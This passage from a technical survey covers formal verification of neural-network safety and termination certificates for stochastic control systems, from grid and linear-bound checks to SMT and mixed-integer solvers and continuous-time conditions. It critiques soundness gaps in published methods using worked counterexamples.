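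Linear bounds also suit the logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues, who use Lipschitz constants for this step. Once V(x') has a linear upper bound, the verifier needs the average of exp(cᵣ·ω) over a noise cell, which has a closed form for uniform and Gaussian noise. The resulting bound on log E[exp(V(x'))] is convex in x and stays convex after subtracting a linear function, so its maximum is still at a corner. For the certificate that proved ρ = 0.9999 in the previous section, one box per side and one noise cell are enough to prove the full logarithmic decrease of 1.33, whereas the grid needed about 25 points.

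### Splitting and pruning

A deep network bends in many places, so the verifier needs small boxes, though not everywhere. Mathiesen and colleagues use branch and bound, which starts from a few large boxes and refines them. To check that a barrier B is at least 1 on the unsafe set, each round works as follows:

1. Split every remaining box in half. For each axis, add the absolute slopes of the lower and upper bounds, multiply by the box's width, and split along the axis with the largest result.
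2. Compute new linear bounds on the halves.
3. Find the smallest value that any upper bound takes on its box. Somewhere, B is at most this value.
4. Discard the boxes that don't touch the unsafe set, and those whose lower bound stays above the value from step 3, because the minimum of B can't lie there.

The search ends with a proof if every remaining lower bound is at least 1. It also ends when the gap between the bounds falls below a set threshold, in which case the result may be inconclusive. The verifier checks the other conditions the same way. For β, it searches for the largest possible expected rise, so it discards boxes whose upper bound is below a rise already known to occur elsewhere.

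Step 4 has a flaw when the sets are not made of boxes. A box at the edge of the unsafe set also contains safe states, and the value from step 3 may come from one of them. If this value is 0.6, the rule discards a box with a lower bound of 0.7, even if that box contains an unsafe state where B is 0.8. The next split may separate those safe states from the unsafe set, and the rule then discards them too. If B is above 1 in everything that remains, the pseudocode reports a false statement as proved.

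The version in Mathiesen's dissertation reports a violation as soon as the value from step 3 is at most 1. This prevents false proofs for the unsafe set but causes some false alarms. The same rule could still make γ or β too small, because the search for a maximum has no fixed threshold at which to stop. Recording the most unfavourable bound among the boxes discarded for their values, and including it in the final result, would fix this. Two of the three benchmarks have circular sets, so the flaw could arise there, though it did not necessarily affect the reported figures.

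### Certified safety on three systems

The main alternative is a polynomial barrier. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, so a solver can prove an inequality between polynomials by writing their difference as a sum of squares. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, searches for the barrier and the squares at the same time. If the dynamics are also polynomial, computing the expected value doesn't require dividing the noise into cells, because the value depends only on moments of the noise such as E[ω] and E[ω²].

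The difficulty is the number of coefficients, which is (n + d)!/(n! d!) for a polynomial of degree d in n variables. After one step of cubic dynamics, a barrier of degree 15 becomes a polynomial of degree 45, which has 1,081 coefficients in two variables and 211,876 in four.

Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two kinds of barrier over ten time steps on a linear population model, a cubic system with two state variables, and a car with two position variables and a heading. Every neural barrier had three hidden layers of 128 units. The dissertation adds two versions that use a fixed grid, with 320 × 320 boxes in two dimensions and 40 × 40 × 60 for the car. The entries are certified lower bounds on the probability of staying safe.

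| Method | Linear | Cubic | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.691 | 0 | failed |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 8 | 0.975 | 0.233 | failed |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 13 | 0.998 | 0.681 | failed |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 15 | 0.99976 | failed | failed |
| Neural barrier, fixed grid, Lipschitz constants | 0.825 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Neural barrier, fixed grid, CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
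| Neural barrier, branch and bound, CROWN | 0.99997 | 0.992 | 0.870 |

On the linear system, the degree-15 polynomial comes close to the neural barrier and takes minutes, while training and checking the network takes a few hours. The network's advantage is much larger on the cubic system, where the unsafe set is split into small pieces, some near the initial states. A polynomial of moderate degree starts rising too far from these pieces.

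On a fixed grid, CROWN did worse than Lipschitz constants and certified nothing. The largest rise in any single box determines β, and the safety bound subtracts β ten times, so an error of 0.1 in one box is enough to reduce the certified probability to zero. Branch and bound concentrates its splits on such boxes. The experiments therefore support combining linear bounds with adaptive splitting, but don't show that linear bounds beat Lipschitz constants on the same boxes. They also don't test Lipschitz constants with adaptive splitting, a combination Badings and colleagues use. None of the three systems has a neural controller. The car, for instance, steers at a constant rate.

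Since the verifier has to divide the state space into boxes anyway, Mathiesen also tries barriers that are constant on each box instead of neural networks. Given bounds on the probability of moving from each box to every other, linear programming finds the best constants. On a two-dimensional linear system with two small unsafe regions, such a barrier certified a safety probability of 0.93 in 69 seconds. A neural barrier certified the same probability in an hour, and a polynomial of degree 30 certified 0.075 in 197 seconds. Mathiesen proves that, as the boxes shrink, the bound from the best piecewise constant barrier approaches the bound from the best barrier of any kind.

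### The barrier outside the state space

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noise cells are infinite, and a linear bound may not exist on them. The 2022 preprint by Mathiesen and colleagues avoids these cells by stopping the process when it leaves the bounded state space X and setting B = 0 outside X. Next states outside X then add nothing to the expected value of B, so only a bounded range of noise has to be considered.

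This is unsound because leaving X counts as unsafe under the preprint's definition, where a process that stops outside X is no longer in the safe set. The earlier counterexample, B = 0, had no unsafe states inside X, but adding an unsafe band around the edge of X doesn't solve the problem, because the noise can carry the state across the band in one step.

In the running example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and X = [−1, 1], suppose the safe set and the initial set are both |x| ≤ 0.9. The barrier B is 1 where |x| is between 0.9 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. It meets the preprint's conditions with γ = 0 and β = 0.05, which would imply a safety probability of at least 0.95 over one step, but the true probability from x = 0.9 is 0.81.

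Setting B = 1 outside X instead increases the expected value at each state by exactly the probability of leaving X in the next step. A correct β is therefore the old one plus the largest such probability over the safe states. For the linear benchmark the correction is negligible, because the edge of X is more than 12 standard deviations from any next state the system would reach without noise. (This takes the stated noise parameter of 0.1 as a standard deviation. If it were the variance, the system could fail in a single step with a probability of about 2%, and the certified 0.99997 would be false.)

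For the cubic benchmark, the correction is as large as 1. All of X except the small unsafe regions counts as safe, including the corner (−3.5, −2). The system moves from there to about (−3.7, −2.9), which is outside X. In the car benchmark, the heading can leave X in a similar way. The certified values for these two systems hold only if the trained barriers happen to be high enough near such states.

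The dissertation reprints the 2023 journal version by Mathiesen and colleagues with minor corrections, and defines the barrier as 1 everywhere outside the safe set. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the network's output everywhere, which would make the safety bound useless, but the surrounding text makes the intended definition clear.) On an infinite noise cell, the barrier's maximum is used as a constant upper bound, which makes the argument sound. Cao and colleagues use the same fix for reach-avoid supermartingales. The barrier can now jump at the edge of the safe set, so when the next state may fall on either side, the upper bound has to lie above both the network's output and 1. The three certified values match the preprint's to all six decimals, and the dissertation doesn't mention a new run.

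### Polynomial barriers for neural dynamics

Linear bounds can also be placed on the dynamics, with a polynomial as the certificate. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz et al., 2022) does this for systems whose dynamics are a neural network with added noise. On each box of states, it encloses the network's output between two linear functions. A sum-of-squares solver must then prove the expected-value condition for every y between those functions, where y is the next state before noise is added. All the expressions are polynomials, so the solver never handles the network itself.

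The running example works with V(x) = x². The noise has variance 0.01/3, so the expected next value is y² + 0.0033. On the box [0.2, 1], the linear bounds on the dynamics coincide at y = 0.5x, and the expected change in V is

0.25x² + 0.0033 − x² = 0.0033 − 0.75x², which is at most −0.026.

With interval bounds, the only constraint on y would be that it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. At x = 0.2, this would allow an expected rise of 0.21, so the proof would need smaller boxes.

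With this approach, the solver finds the barrier and its proof together, so there is no trained certificate to check afterwards. However, the approach still has the size problem of polynomials, and it adds the components of y as extra variables. The polynomial baseline in the comparison above used the same kind of encoding for the car's sine and cosine and ran out of memory with only three state variables.

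### Linear bounds on gradients

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies linear bounds to continuous-time systems without noise. A control barrier function B is nonnegative only at safe states. Wherever B is nonnegative, some permitted control input must keep it from falling too fast, which lets the controller keep the system safe forever. This condition multiplies the gradient of B by the dynamics, so bounds on B alone are not enough to verify it.

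By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of one matrix per layer. The method bounds each matrix by linear functions and then has to bound their products. For this it uses McCormick relaxation. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and so

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀,

which is linear in p and q. The same step handles the product of the gradient and the dynamics. The verifier divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and splits undecided ones along their longest edge, because the condition mixes the state variables in ways that suit boxes badly. Opposite bounds can also prove that the condition fails in a simplex, which gives the learner a genuine counterexample.

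On two benchmarks whose networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the symbolic solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The slowest benchmark required 36 minutes and about three million simplices, although its network also had two hidden layers of 64 units.

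In discrete time with noise, the verifier no longer needs the gradient. It would bound B after one step by a function linear in the state and the noise, and integrate that function as above. It could keep the simplices, since a linear function reaches its maximum over a simplex at a corner, but it would need a bound for each noise cell in every simplex. The controller would have to choose its input before the noise acts, so one input would have to satisfy the condition on average. In continuous time, random disturbances add the second derivatives of B to the condition. Vertovec and colleagues bound only first derivatives, so their method would need another round of products and relaxations. It would then bound the probability of staying safe instead of guaranteeing that the system never leaves the set.

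## Checking the condition with symbolic solvers

Grids and linear relaxations replace the expected-decrease condition with a stricter one that is easier to compute. If the original condition can be written as a formula, a symbolic solver can check it directly. The solver searches for a state outside the target where V does not fall by ε in expectation. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. This method doesn't require choosing a mesh size or lose any margin to approximation.

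### The query for the running example

Suppose that w in the running example is −0.1 or 0.1, each with probability 1/2. The expected next value is then the average of two copies of the certificate, one for each next state. For ε = 0.1, the solver has to find real numbers x, y₁ and y₂ such that

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and either x < −0.2 or x > 0.2;
- y₁ = x − 0.5x − 0.1 and y₂ = x − 0.5x + 0.1;
- ½V(y₁) + ½V(y₂) > V(x) − 0.1, with V(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

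A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for arithmetic. The main choices here are whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Three copies of V with two units each give 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and within a pattern only linear inequalities remain. For most patterns, these inequalities are contradictory. If x > 0.2, both next states are positive, so the last line becomes 0.5x > x − 0.1, which means x < 0.2, a contradiction. The case x < −0.2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The query therefore has no solution, which proves the full decrease of 0.1. A grid can't prove ε = 0.1 however fine it is, because the true decrease approaches 0.1 at the edge of the target and the grid check always subtracts a positive amount.

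With ε = 0.11, the query has solutions, such as x = 0.21, where V falls by only 0.105. The solver also doesn't need a bounded state space. Without the constraint −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the query for ε = 0.1 leads to the same contradictions.

### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer solver maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes how verification problems often fit this form. In the running example, the solver would maximise ½V(y₁) + ½V(y₂) − V(x) outside the target. The maximum is −0.1, so the largest valid ε is 0.1. The solver finds this value, whereas an SMT query needs a value of ε to test.

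*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) gives the encoding of a unit y = ReLU(z) whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0. It adds a variable t that is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

When t = 1, the constraints force y = z, and when t = 0, they force y = 0. If t can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives CROWN's linear upper bound for the unit. The solver starts from this relaxation and removes its error by branch and bound on t. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the 0–1 variables replace the either-or formulas of an earlier encoding, which produced too many branches.

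A unit needs no 0–1 variable if its input can't change sign, so tight intervals shorten the search. On the state box [0.2, 1], the exact ranges of y₁ and y₂ are [0, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.6], so every unit is fixed. IBP gives the wider ranges [−0.4, 0.8] and [−0.2, 1], which leave four units undecided.

Linear constraints can't express the sine in a pendulum's dynamics. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) therefore encloses the dynamics between linear bounds on each region of states, which makes the check somewhat conservative again. The paper's system has a neural controller but no noise. Handling noise with finitely many values would only require more copies of the certificate in the constraints.

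The two kinds of solver also differ in how exact their arithmetic is. Z3, an SMT solver, computes with exact numbers, so it avoids the rounding problem from the noise-cell check. Gurobi, one of the mixed-integer solvers that *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) suggests for such problems, uses floating-point numbers and by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶, so its proofs need a small safety margin.

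### When the expected value has a formula

Noise with finitely many values always gives a formula, as in the query above. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs*, use a marble collector as an example. Each draw yields a red marble with probability 0.01 and a blue one otherwise, and the collector stops after reaching a target number of each colour. If r and b are the numbers still missing, the expected next value is

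0.01 · V(r − 1, b) + 0.99 · V(r, b − 1).

The sum r + b falls by 1 on every draw, but it isn't a ranking supermartingale, because b can become arbitrarily negative while the collector waits for a red marble. The paper states that no polynomial works either. Its method learned the network

V(r, b) = ReLU(r + 11) + ReLU(b + 11),

which is never negative. While red marbles are missing, the first unit alone falls by 0.01 on average, and while blue ones are missing, the second falls by 0.99. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0.01. The added 11s matter if the solver treats r and b as real numbers. Without them, the first unit would fall by less and less as r approached zero, and no fixed ε would work.

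Some continuous noise also gives a formula. With w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], integrating |0.5x + w| on either side of its kink gives

- 0.5|x| if |x| ≥ 0.2;
- 1.25x² + 0.05 if |x| < 0.2.

With these formulas, a solver for polynomial arithmetic can prove the full decrease of 0.0375 for the smaller target |x| ≤ 0.1. Linear bounds proved a decrease of only 0.017 for this target, even after splitting.

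This works because a network with one hidden layer is a sum of units, so the solver can integrate each unit separately. In a deeper network, the kinks of one layer pass through the next, and the number of pieces multiplies. Gaussian noise is a problem even for a single ReLU unit, because the unit's average output contains the normal cumulative distribution function, which is not a polynomial.

For most continuous noise, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy replace ReLU with squaring. The expected value of (ax + b)² depends only on the mean and variance of the next state, and many distributions have formulas for these. This covers Gaussian noise whose correlation is itself random, and exponential noise whose rate depends on the state. One program draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. But it uses the draw only to choose between two branches, so the verifier needs only their probabilities.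 One of these is ½ − arctan(10)/π, about 0.032. This can't be written in polynomial arithmetic, so the query allows any value in a small interval around it.

The prototype derives the expected value automatically only for noise that takes finitely many values. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the formulas for the expected value by hand, so the proofs also depend on those derivations being correct. The later paper *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) obtains the formulas with PSI, a tool for exact symbolic inference on probabilistic programs.

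### Proving that programs terminate

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy tested their method on 30 single-loop programs with random choices, 18 with only discrete noise and 12 with continuous noise. All the certificates had one hidden layer. The one that took longest to train, for a program that collects three kinds of marble, had three ReLU units. Before each check, the method rounded the trained weights in 80 to 120 ways and passed the rounded networks to Z3. Rounding can set a weight to exactly zero, which training rarely does.

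For each program, at least 8 of 10 runs produced a valid certificate. In the median run, checking took less than 8 seconds in total for every program, while training took up to 70 seconds. For two programs with state-dependent Gaussian noise, the researchers had to limit Z3 to 200 milliseconds and 5 seconds per candidate, respectively, and skip any candidate that took longer.

An older tool that searches for linear certificates proved all 18 programs from an existing benchmark collection in about 0.02 seconds or less each. But neither it nor two other older tools could prove any of the 12 programs that the paper added, which include the marble collector and most of those with unusual distributions.

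### Bounding the probability of failure

Abate, Edwards and colleagues use the same approach to bound the probability that a program ever enters a bad set. Their V is a stochastic barrier function with β = 0, so V(x) is an upper bound on the failure probability from x. Z3 searches for a bad state where V is below 1, a state outside the bad set from which V rises in expectation, or an initial state where V is at least p. A binary search chooses the bound p. In an earlier version of the paper, Abate et al. (2023) note that the searches for these violations can run in parallel.

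The 17 benchmark programs model robots and unreliable hardware. The networks have either one hidden layer of one to four ReLU units or two hidden layers, with three units and then one. For four programs, no linear certificate exists. Of the remaining 13, the network gave a clearly better bound on six and a slightly worse one on seven. The table shows average bounds for five programs, from runs that used the symbolic expected value in both training and the check.

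| Program | Hidden units | Linear bound | Neural bound | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| persist_2d | 3, then 1 | none | 0.1175 | 75 s |
| cliff_crossing | 4 | 0.4546 | 0.0591 | 29 s |
| faulty_concave | 3, then 1 | 0.1819 | 0.1356 | 8 s |
| repulse100 | 3 | 0.0991 | 0.0268 | 4 s |
| faulty_walk | 1 | 0.0121 | 0.0166 | 3 s |

In faulty_concave, hardware faults become ten times more likely partway through the run. A tight certificate for this program has to be concave, but a sum of ReLU units is always convex, so the network needs a second layer. The last row shows a typical case where the neural certificate did worse than the linear method. The linear method had an advantage because it used hand-written limits on the reachable states, while the neural certificate had to satisfy its conditions everywhere.

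An exact check doesn't make the probability bound tight. In repulse100, a robot starts at position 10 and moves down by 2 or up by 1 with equal probability. It fails if it passes 100 before dropping below 0. Let φ ≈ 1.618 be the golden ratio. The function φ^(x − 101) has an expected change of zero, because ½φ⁻² + ½φ = 1, and it is at least 1 from position 101 upwards. The failure probability is therefore at most φ⁻⁹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁹, but the neural certificate gives a bound of 0.0268. Its three ReLU units can't closely approximate an exponential curve over 90 steps. The logarithm of φ^(x − 101) is linear, which suits the logRASMs of Badings and colleagues, but their condition contains exponentials, which polynomial arithmetic doesn't cover.

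### Why solver time grows

These networks are far smaller than the certificates with three layers of 128 units that grid methods have verified. None of the programs contains a neural controller, which would add its own units to the query.

Each ReLU unit can double the number of activation patterns. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and with the number of units per layer. Noise makes this worse because every noise value needs its own copy of the certificate. If p noise components take k values each, the query contains kᵖ + 1 copies.

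In low dimensions, most patterns are impossible. In the running example, only 4 of the 64 occur at more than a single point. Suppose the closed loop is linear with two state variables, and V has one hidden layer of 128 units. Each unit in each copy of V switches along a line, and N lines cut the plane into at most N(N + 1)/2 + 1 regions. Two noise values give 384 lines and at most about 74,000 regions, while 144 noise values give 18,560 lines and up to 172 million regions. A solver can rule out many regions at once but is not guaranteed to. The work of a grid check grows only linearly with the number of noise values.

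Nonlinear formulas can also take longer to check. Algorithms can in principle always decide polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but the known general ones can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Abate et al. also warn that the symbolic expected value itself may become intractable for large programs.

Abate describes an alternative that replaces the SMT solver with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) try to make it easier to find a certificate. They prove that, with a suitable reward, a value function from reinforcement learning encodes a valid certificate if the controller satisfies the property with probability 1 and certain waiting times are bounded. But a learned value function is only approximate, so it still needs to be checked. Their experiments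 use a finite grid world, where a program can check every state.

### Timeouts and false alarms

An exact solver can prove the condition, find a state that actually violates it, or time out. A timeout gives no information about the certificate and leaves the learner no state to train on. Skipping slow candidates, as in the Gaussian programs above, is sound but may discard valid certificates.

A grid check takes a predictable amount of time, but the violations it reports may be spurious. In the running example with two noise values and mesh size 0.06, the first grid point outside the target is x = 0.26. V falls by 0.13 there, but the check requires a decrease of more than 0.15, so it fails even though the condition holds at every state in the cell.

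Solvers that approximate can also report false violations. A mixed-integer solver may return a state that appears to violate the condition only because the linear bounds on the dynamics are loose. The solver dReal, which accepts functions such as sine, tolerates a small numerical error. If it finds no violation, the condition is proved, but a state it returns may only come close to violating the condition. Even an exact solver can return a state that the program never reaches. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy then have to add constraints that describe the reachable states, or the search for a certificate may never end.

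A verifier could combine the two methods by passing only the failed cells to a solver. Few units can switch inside a small cell, so the solver has fewer activation patterns to check. In the cell around x = 0.26, which covers 0.2 to 0.32, both next states are nonnegative, so only one pattern is possible and the solver needs to check only one linear inequality.

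## The condition in continuous time

Pendulums and drones move continuously, so a discrete-time model of them depends on a time step that the modeller chooses. A shorter step makes the model more accurate but the grid check harder. Over a short step of length h, V falls by an amount proportional to h. The allowance τK doesn't shrink with h, because the next state moves almost one for one with the present state, which keeps K at about 2 · L_V or more. The mesh size therefore has to shrink along with the time step. A continuous-time condition avoids this by bounding the rate at which V falls on average.

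### From an expected change to a rate

A stochastic differential equation describes a closed loop in continuous time:

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW.

The drift b(x) is the velocity that the dynamics and the controller produce without noise. The diffusion σ(x) scales the noise, and W is a Wiener process, whose change over a time h is Gaussian with mean zero and variance h. A typical change in W is therefore of size √h, which is much larger than h when h is small.

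With one state variable, the state after a short time h is roughly x + bh + σ√h · Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Expanding V to second order gives

V(X) ≈ V(x) + V′(x) · (bh + σ√h · Z) + ½V″(x) · (bh + σ√h · Z)².

Now take the average. Z has mean zero, so the first-order noise term vanishes. Z² has mean 1, so the square contributes σ²h, plus a term in h² that is negligible for small h. Dividing the expected change by h and letting h go to zero leaves bV′ + ½σ²V″. With several state variables, the same calculation gives

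GV(x) = ∇V(x) · b(x) + ½ tr(σ(x)σ(x)ᵀ ∇²V(x)),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. G is the generator of the process, and the expected-decrease condition becomes GV(x) ≤ −ζ outside the target for some ζ > 0. Dynkin's formula says that the expected change in V up to a stopping time is the expected integral of GV along the way. If V is nonnegative, the system therefore reaches the target in an expected time of at most V(x₀)/ζ, as with a ranking supermartingale.

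### Where noise stops the decrease

Take V(x) = x² and dX = −aX dt + s dW, with a > 0 and constant noise s. Then V′ = 2x and V″ = 2, so

GV(x) = −2ax² + s².

Without noise, V falls everywhere except at zero. With noise, it rises on average wherever |x| < s/√(2a), because the drift is weak there and the noise term is the same at every state. The values a = log 2 and s = 0.0785 match the running example, since the average state halves in one unit of time and the noise variance over that time is the same. V then rises on average for |x| < 0.067. Outside the target |x| ≤ 0.2, GV is at most −0.049, so the condition holds.

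If the noise is proportional to the state, as in dX = −aX dt + sX dW, then GV = (s² − 2a)x², which is negative everywhere except at zero when s² < 2a. Noise can even stabilise a system. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) considers dX = aX dt + sX dW with a = 0.4, which grows exponentially without noise but converges to zero with probability 1 if s > √(2a), or about 0.89. The certificate x² can't prove this, because its expected value rises. But for s = 1, V(x) = |x|^0.1 has GV = −0.005|x|^0.1. This function is concave on each side of zero, so random pushes lower it on average.

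### Bounding the derivatives of a network

The verifier no longer needs noise cells, because the generator contains no integral over the noise. It does need bounds on the first and second derivatives of V. This rules out an ordinary ReLU network, because its second derivative is zero on each linear piece and doesn't exist at the corners between pieces.

Ignoring the corners can lead to a false proof. Let dX = −dt + dW, with start x = 1, target x ≤ 0 and unsafe states x ≥ 2. The network V(x) = x + 98 · ReLU(x − 1) is 1 at the start and 100 at x = 2. Its slope is 1 or 99, so GV is −1 or −99 on the two pieces, which would imply a failure probability of at most 0.01. The true probability is 1/(e² + 1), or about 0.12. The error comes from ignoring the upward kink at x = 1, where noise raises V on average. With the smooth function log(1 + e^(10z))/10 in place of ReLU(z), the second derivative of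 V at x = 1 is 245 and GV is about +72, so the check correctly fails.

Corners are easier to handle without noise. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) splits the barrier into linear pieces and checks each piece and the places where the pieces meet. For stochastic systems, Neustroev and colleagues use the smooth activations tanh and softplus.

For a network with one hidden layer, V(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · φ(wᵢ · x + dᵢ) with activation φ, the second derivative in the direction of variable j is

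Σᵢ cᵢ · wᵢⱼ² · φ″(wᵢ · x + dᵢ).

The noise term is quadratic in the first-layer weights, so doubling them can quadruple it. In deeper networks, each layer adds a term that multiplies φ″ by products of the other layers' slopes, and interval arithmetic loses some precision in every product.

Linear relaxations can reduce this loss. Vertovec and colleagues bound only first derivatives, but *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) also bounds second derivatives. It deals with networks trained to solve partial differential equations, where the error to be bounded is likewise a formula in the network's derivatives. Its method, ∂-CROWN, reuses the CROWN bounds on each layer's inputs instead of propagating every derivative all the way back, so the computation grows linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically. The paper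 leaves out mixed second derivatives, which appear in the generator when the noise on different state variables is correlated.

One of their examples also shows why sampling is risky here. For a published network that models the spread of groundwater contaminants, the largest error was 0.0011 over 10,000 random points but 21.09 over a million.

A coarser option is to bound the size of ∇²V globally. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives such a bound for networks with known Lipschitz bounds and twice-differentiable activations. If the spectral norm of ∇²V is at most M, the noise term is at most ½M · tr(σσᵀ). This estimate ignores the sign of the second derivatives, so it would fail for certificates like |x|^0.1, which decrease in expectation only because their second derivative is negative.

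### The first verified neural certificates

Neustroev and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify neural certificates for continuous-time stochastic control. In a version that doesn't depend on time, their rule uses four levels a < b < A < B and requires that

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ A at every initial state and V(x) ≥ B at every unsafe state;
- the states with V(x) ≤ b lie inside the target;
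- GV(x) ≤ −ζ wherever V(x) is between a and B.

As with a RASM, V reaches the level a before the level B with probability at least 1 − A/B, so the system reaches the target safely with at least that probability.

Training needs only the values of the drift and diffusion at sampled states. Each step samples 256 states and adds up how far V violates each condition at those states. The loss also includes the product of the layers' norms, which keeps the weights small and the later bounds tighter. The verifier only has to prove a probability of 0.9, but training uses a target of B = 40A, which would give 0.975, to leave room for loose bounds.

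After every 1,000 training steps, the verifier divides the state space into equal boxes and bounds V on each with IBP. If these bounds give a high enough probability, it bounds GV in the same way and splits every undecided box in half along each axis. It often has to split, because the bounds on GV are much looser than those on V.

Both benchmarks have two state variables. One is a pendulum that must swing up from near its lowest point, with noise on the angular velocity. Its certificate has two hidden layers of 32 units. The other is a geometric Brownian motion, whose noise is proportional to the state. The table gives averages over five runs on a laptop.

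| | Pendulum | Geometric Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | two hidden layers of 64 units | u = −x |
| Boxes at the start | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| Rounds of splitting | up to 5 | up to 2 |
| Time per check | 14.9 s | 21.1 s |
| Checks per run | 3.2 | 11.2 |

All runs met the required reach-avoid probability of 0.9, but the second benchmark is not very demanding. A probability of 0.88 can be proved by hand with V(x) = ‖x‖⁷⁵ (Euclidean norm), which satisfies the decrease condition. This assumes that the drift adds u. The printed equation subtracts it, which would push the state away from the target, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

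The reach-avoid proof has two gaps that are easy to close. As printed, the verifier checks GV only in boxes where V lies entirely between the two levels, so it skips boxes that straddle a level. It should check every box where V overlaps that range. The proof also assumes that the system never leaves the state space, but in both benchmarks the noise can push it out through edges that don't count as unsafe. Requiring V ≥ B on the whole edge of the state space would fix this. No condition is needed beyond the edge, because a continuous path can't jump over it as a discrete-time path can.

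A more serious problem affects the paper's second guarantee, that the system then stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − a/b. The proof applies the maximal inequality after V has reached a, but the conditions don't limit GV where V is below a. V can therefore rise from a towards b any number of times. In the continuous version of the running example, V = x² satisfies the conditions inside the target |x| ≤ 0.2 with a = 0.005 and b = 0.04, so the system would stay in the target with probability at least 0.875. But it leaves with probability 1, after about 61 units of time on average if it starts at zero.

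The pendulum's noise is also constant, so the pendulum too must eventually leave its target, and the claimed probability of 0.9 can't hold over an infinite horizon. The guarantee would be correct if GV ≤ 0 also held below a, which is possible when the noise is zero at the resting point. Otherwise, if GV is at most c wherever V ≤ b, the system stays in the target for a time T with probability at least 1 − (a + cT)/b, by the same argument as for stochastic barrier functions. In the example, this bound is 0.72 for T = 1.

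*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same pendulum controller as a benchmark and also trains controllers together with their certificates. Joint training reached a required reach-avoid probability of 0.95 in every case study where it was used, including a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables.

### When a smooth certificate must exist

Requiring second derivatives might exclude systems that are safe but have no smooth certificate. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, gives assumptions under which this can't happen. In their simplest form, the conditions ask for a function v and a discount rate α > 0 such that

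- v(x) ≥ ρ at every initial state;
- Gv(x) ≥ αv(x) at every safe state outside the target;
- v(x) ≤ 1 on the edge of the target and v(x) ≤ 0 on the edge of the safe set.

This is the continuous-time form of the discrete-time discounted certificate. It replaces E[α^τ] with E[e^(−αT)], where T is the time at which the system safely reaches the target.

The proof assumes that the noise acts in every direction with at least some minimum strength (uniform ellipticity). It also assumes a bounded safe set, smooth edges, a compact initial set and a success probability strictly above ρ at every initial state. Uniformly elliptic noise smooths the averaged function, so v has continuous second derivatives up to the edges, whereas the discrete-time certificate could have jumps. The rest of the proof is as in discrete time, except that the polynomial or smooth network must approximate the first two derivatives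 of v as well as v itself.

Neither of Neustroev and colleagues' benchmarks meets these assumptions. The pendulum has noise on only one of its two variables. In the geometric Brownian motion, the noise on each variable vanishes when that variable is zero. Both benchmarks also use sets that are boxes, which have corners. Certificates exist for some such systems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

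One of Xue's examples shows how much the shape of the certificate matters. The system is dX = −X dt + (√2/2)X dW. It starts between 0.7 and 0.9 and has to reach 0.1 before 1. From 0.9 it succeeds with probability 0.4095. For V(x) = xᵖ,

GV = p · ((p − 1)/4 − 1) · xᵖ,

which is negative for p between 0 and 5. The certificate x² proves a probability of only 0.19, while x^4.9 proves 0.403. Xue's solver found a polynomial of degree 8 that proves 0.408 with α = 0.001. With α = 0.1, it proved at most 0.3 at any degree tried. Some of its failures must be numerical, because it proved 0.3 at degree 8 but not at degree 10, although every polynomial of degree 8 also counts as one of degree at most 10.

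*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a similar result for safety over a finite time, under the same assumptions on the noise and the safe set, using certificates that also depend on the time remaining. For a Wiener process that starts within 0.1 of zero, the probability of leaving (−1, 1) within one unit of time is at most 0.634. With polynomials of degree 4, the proven upper bound was 0.8, and a bound of 0.66 required degree 16.

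### Checking only at discrete time steps

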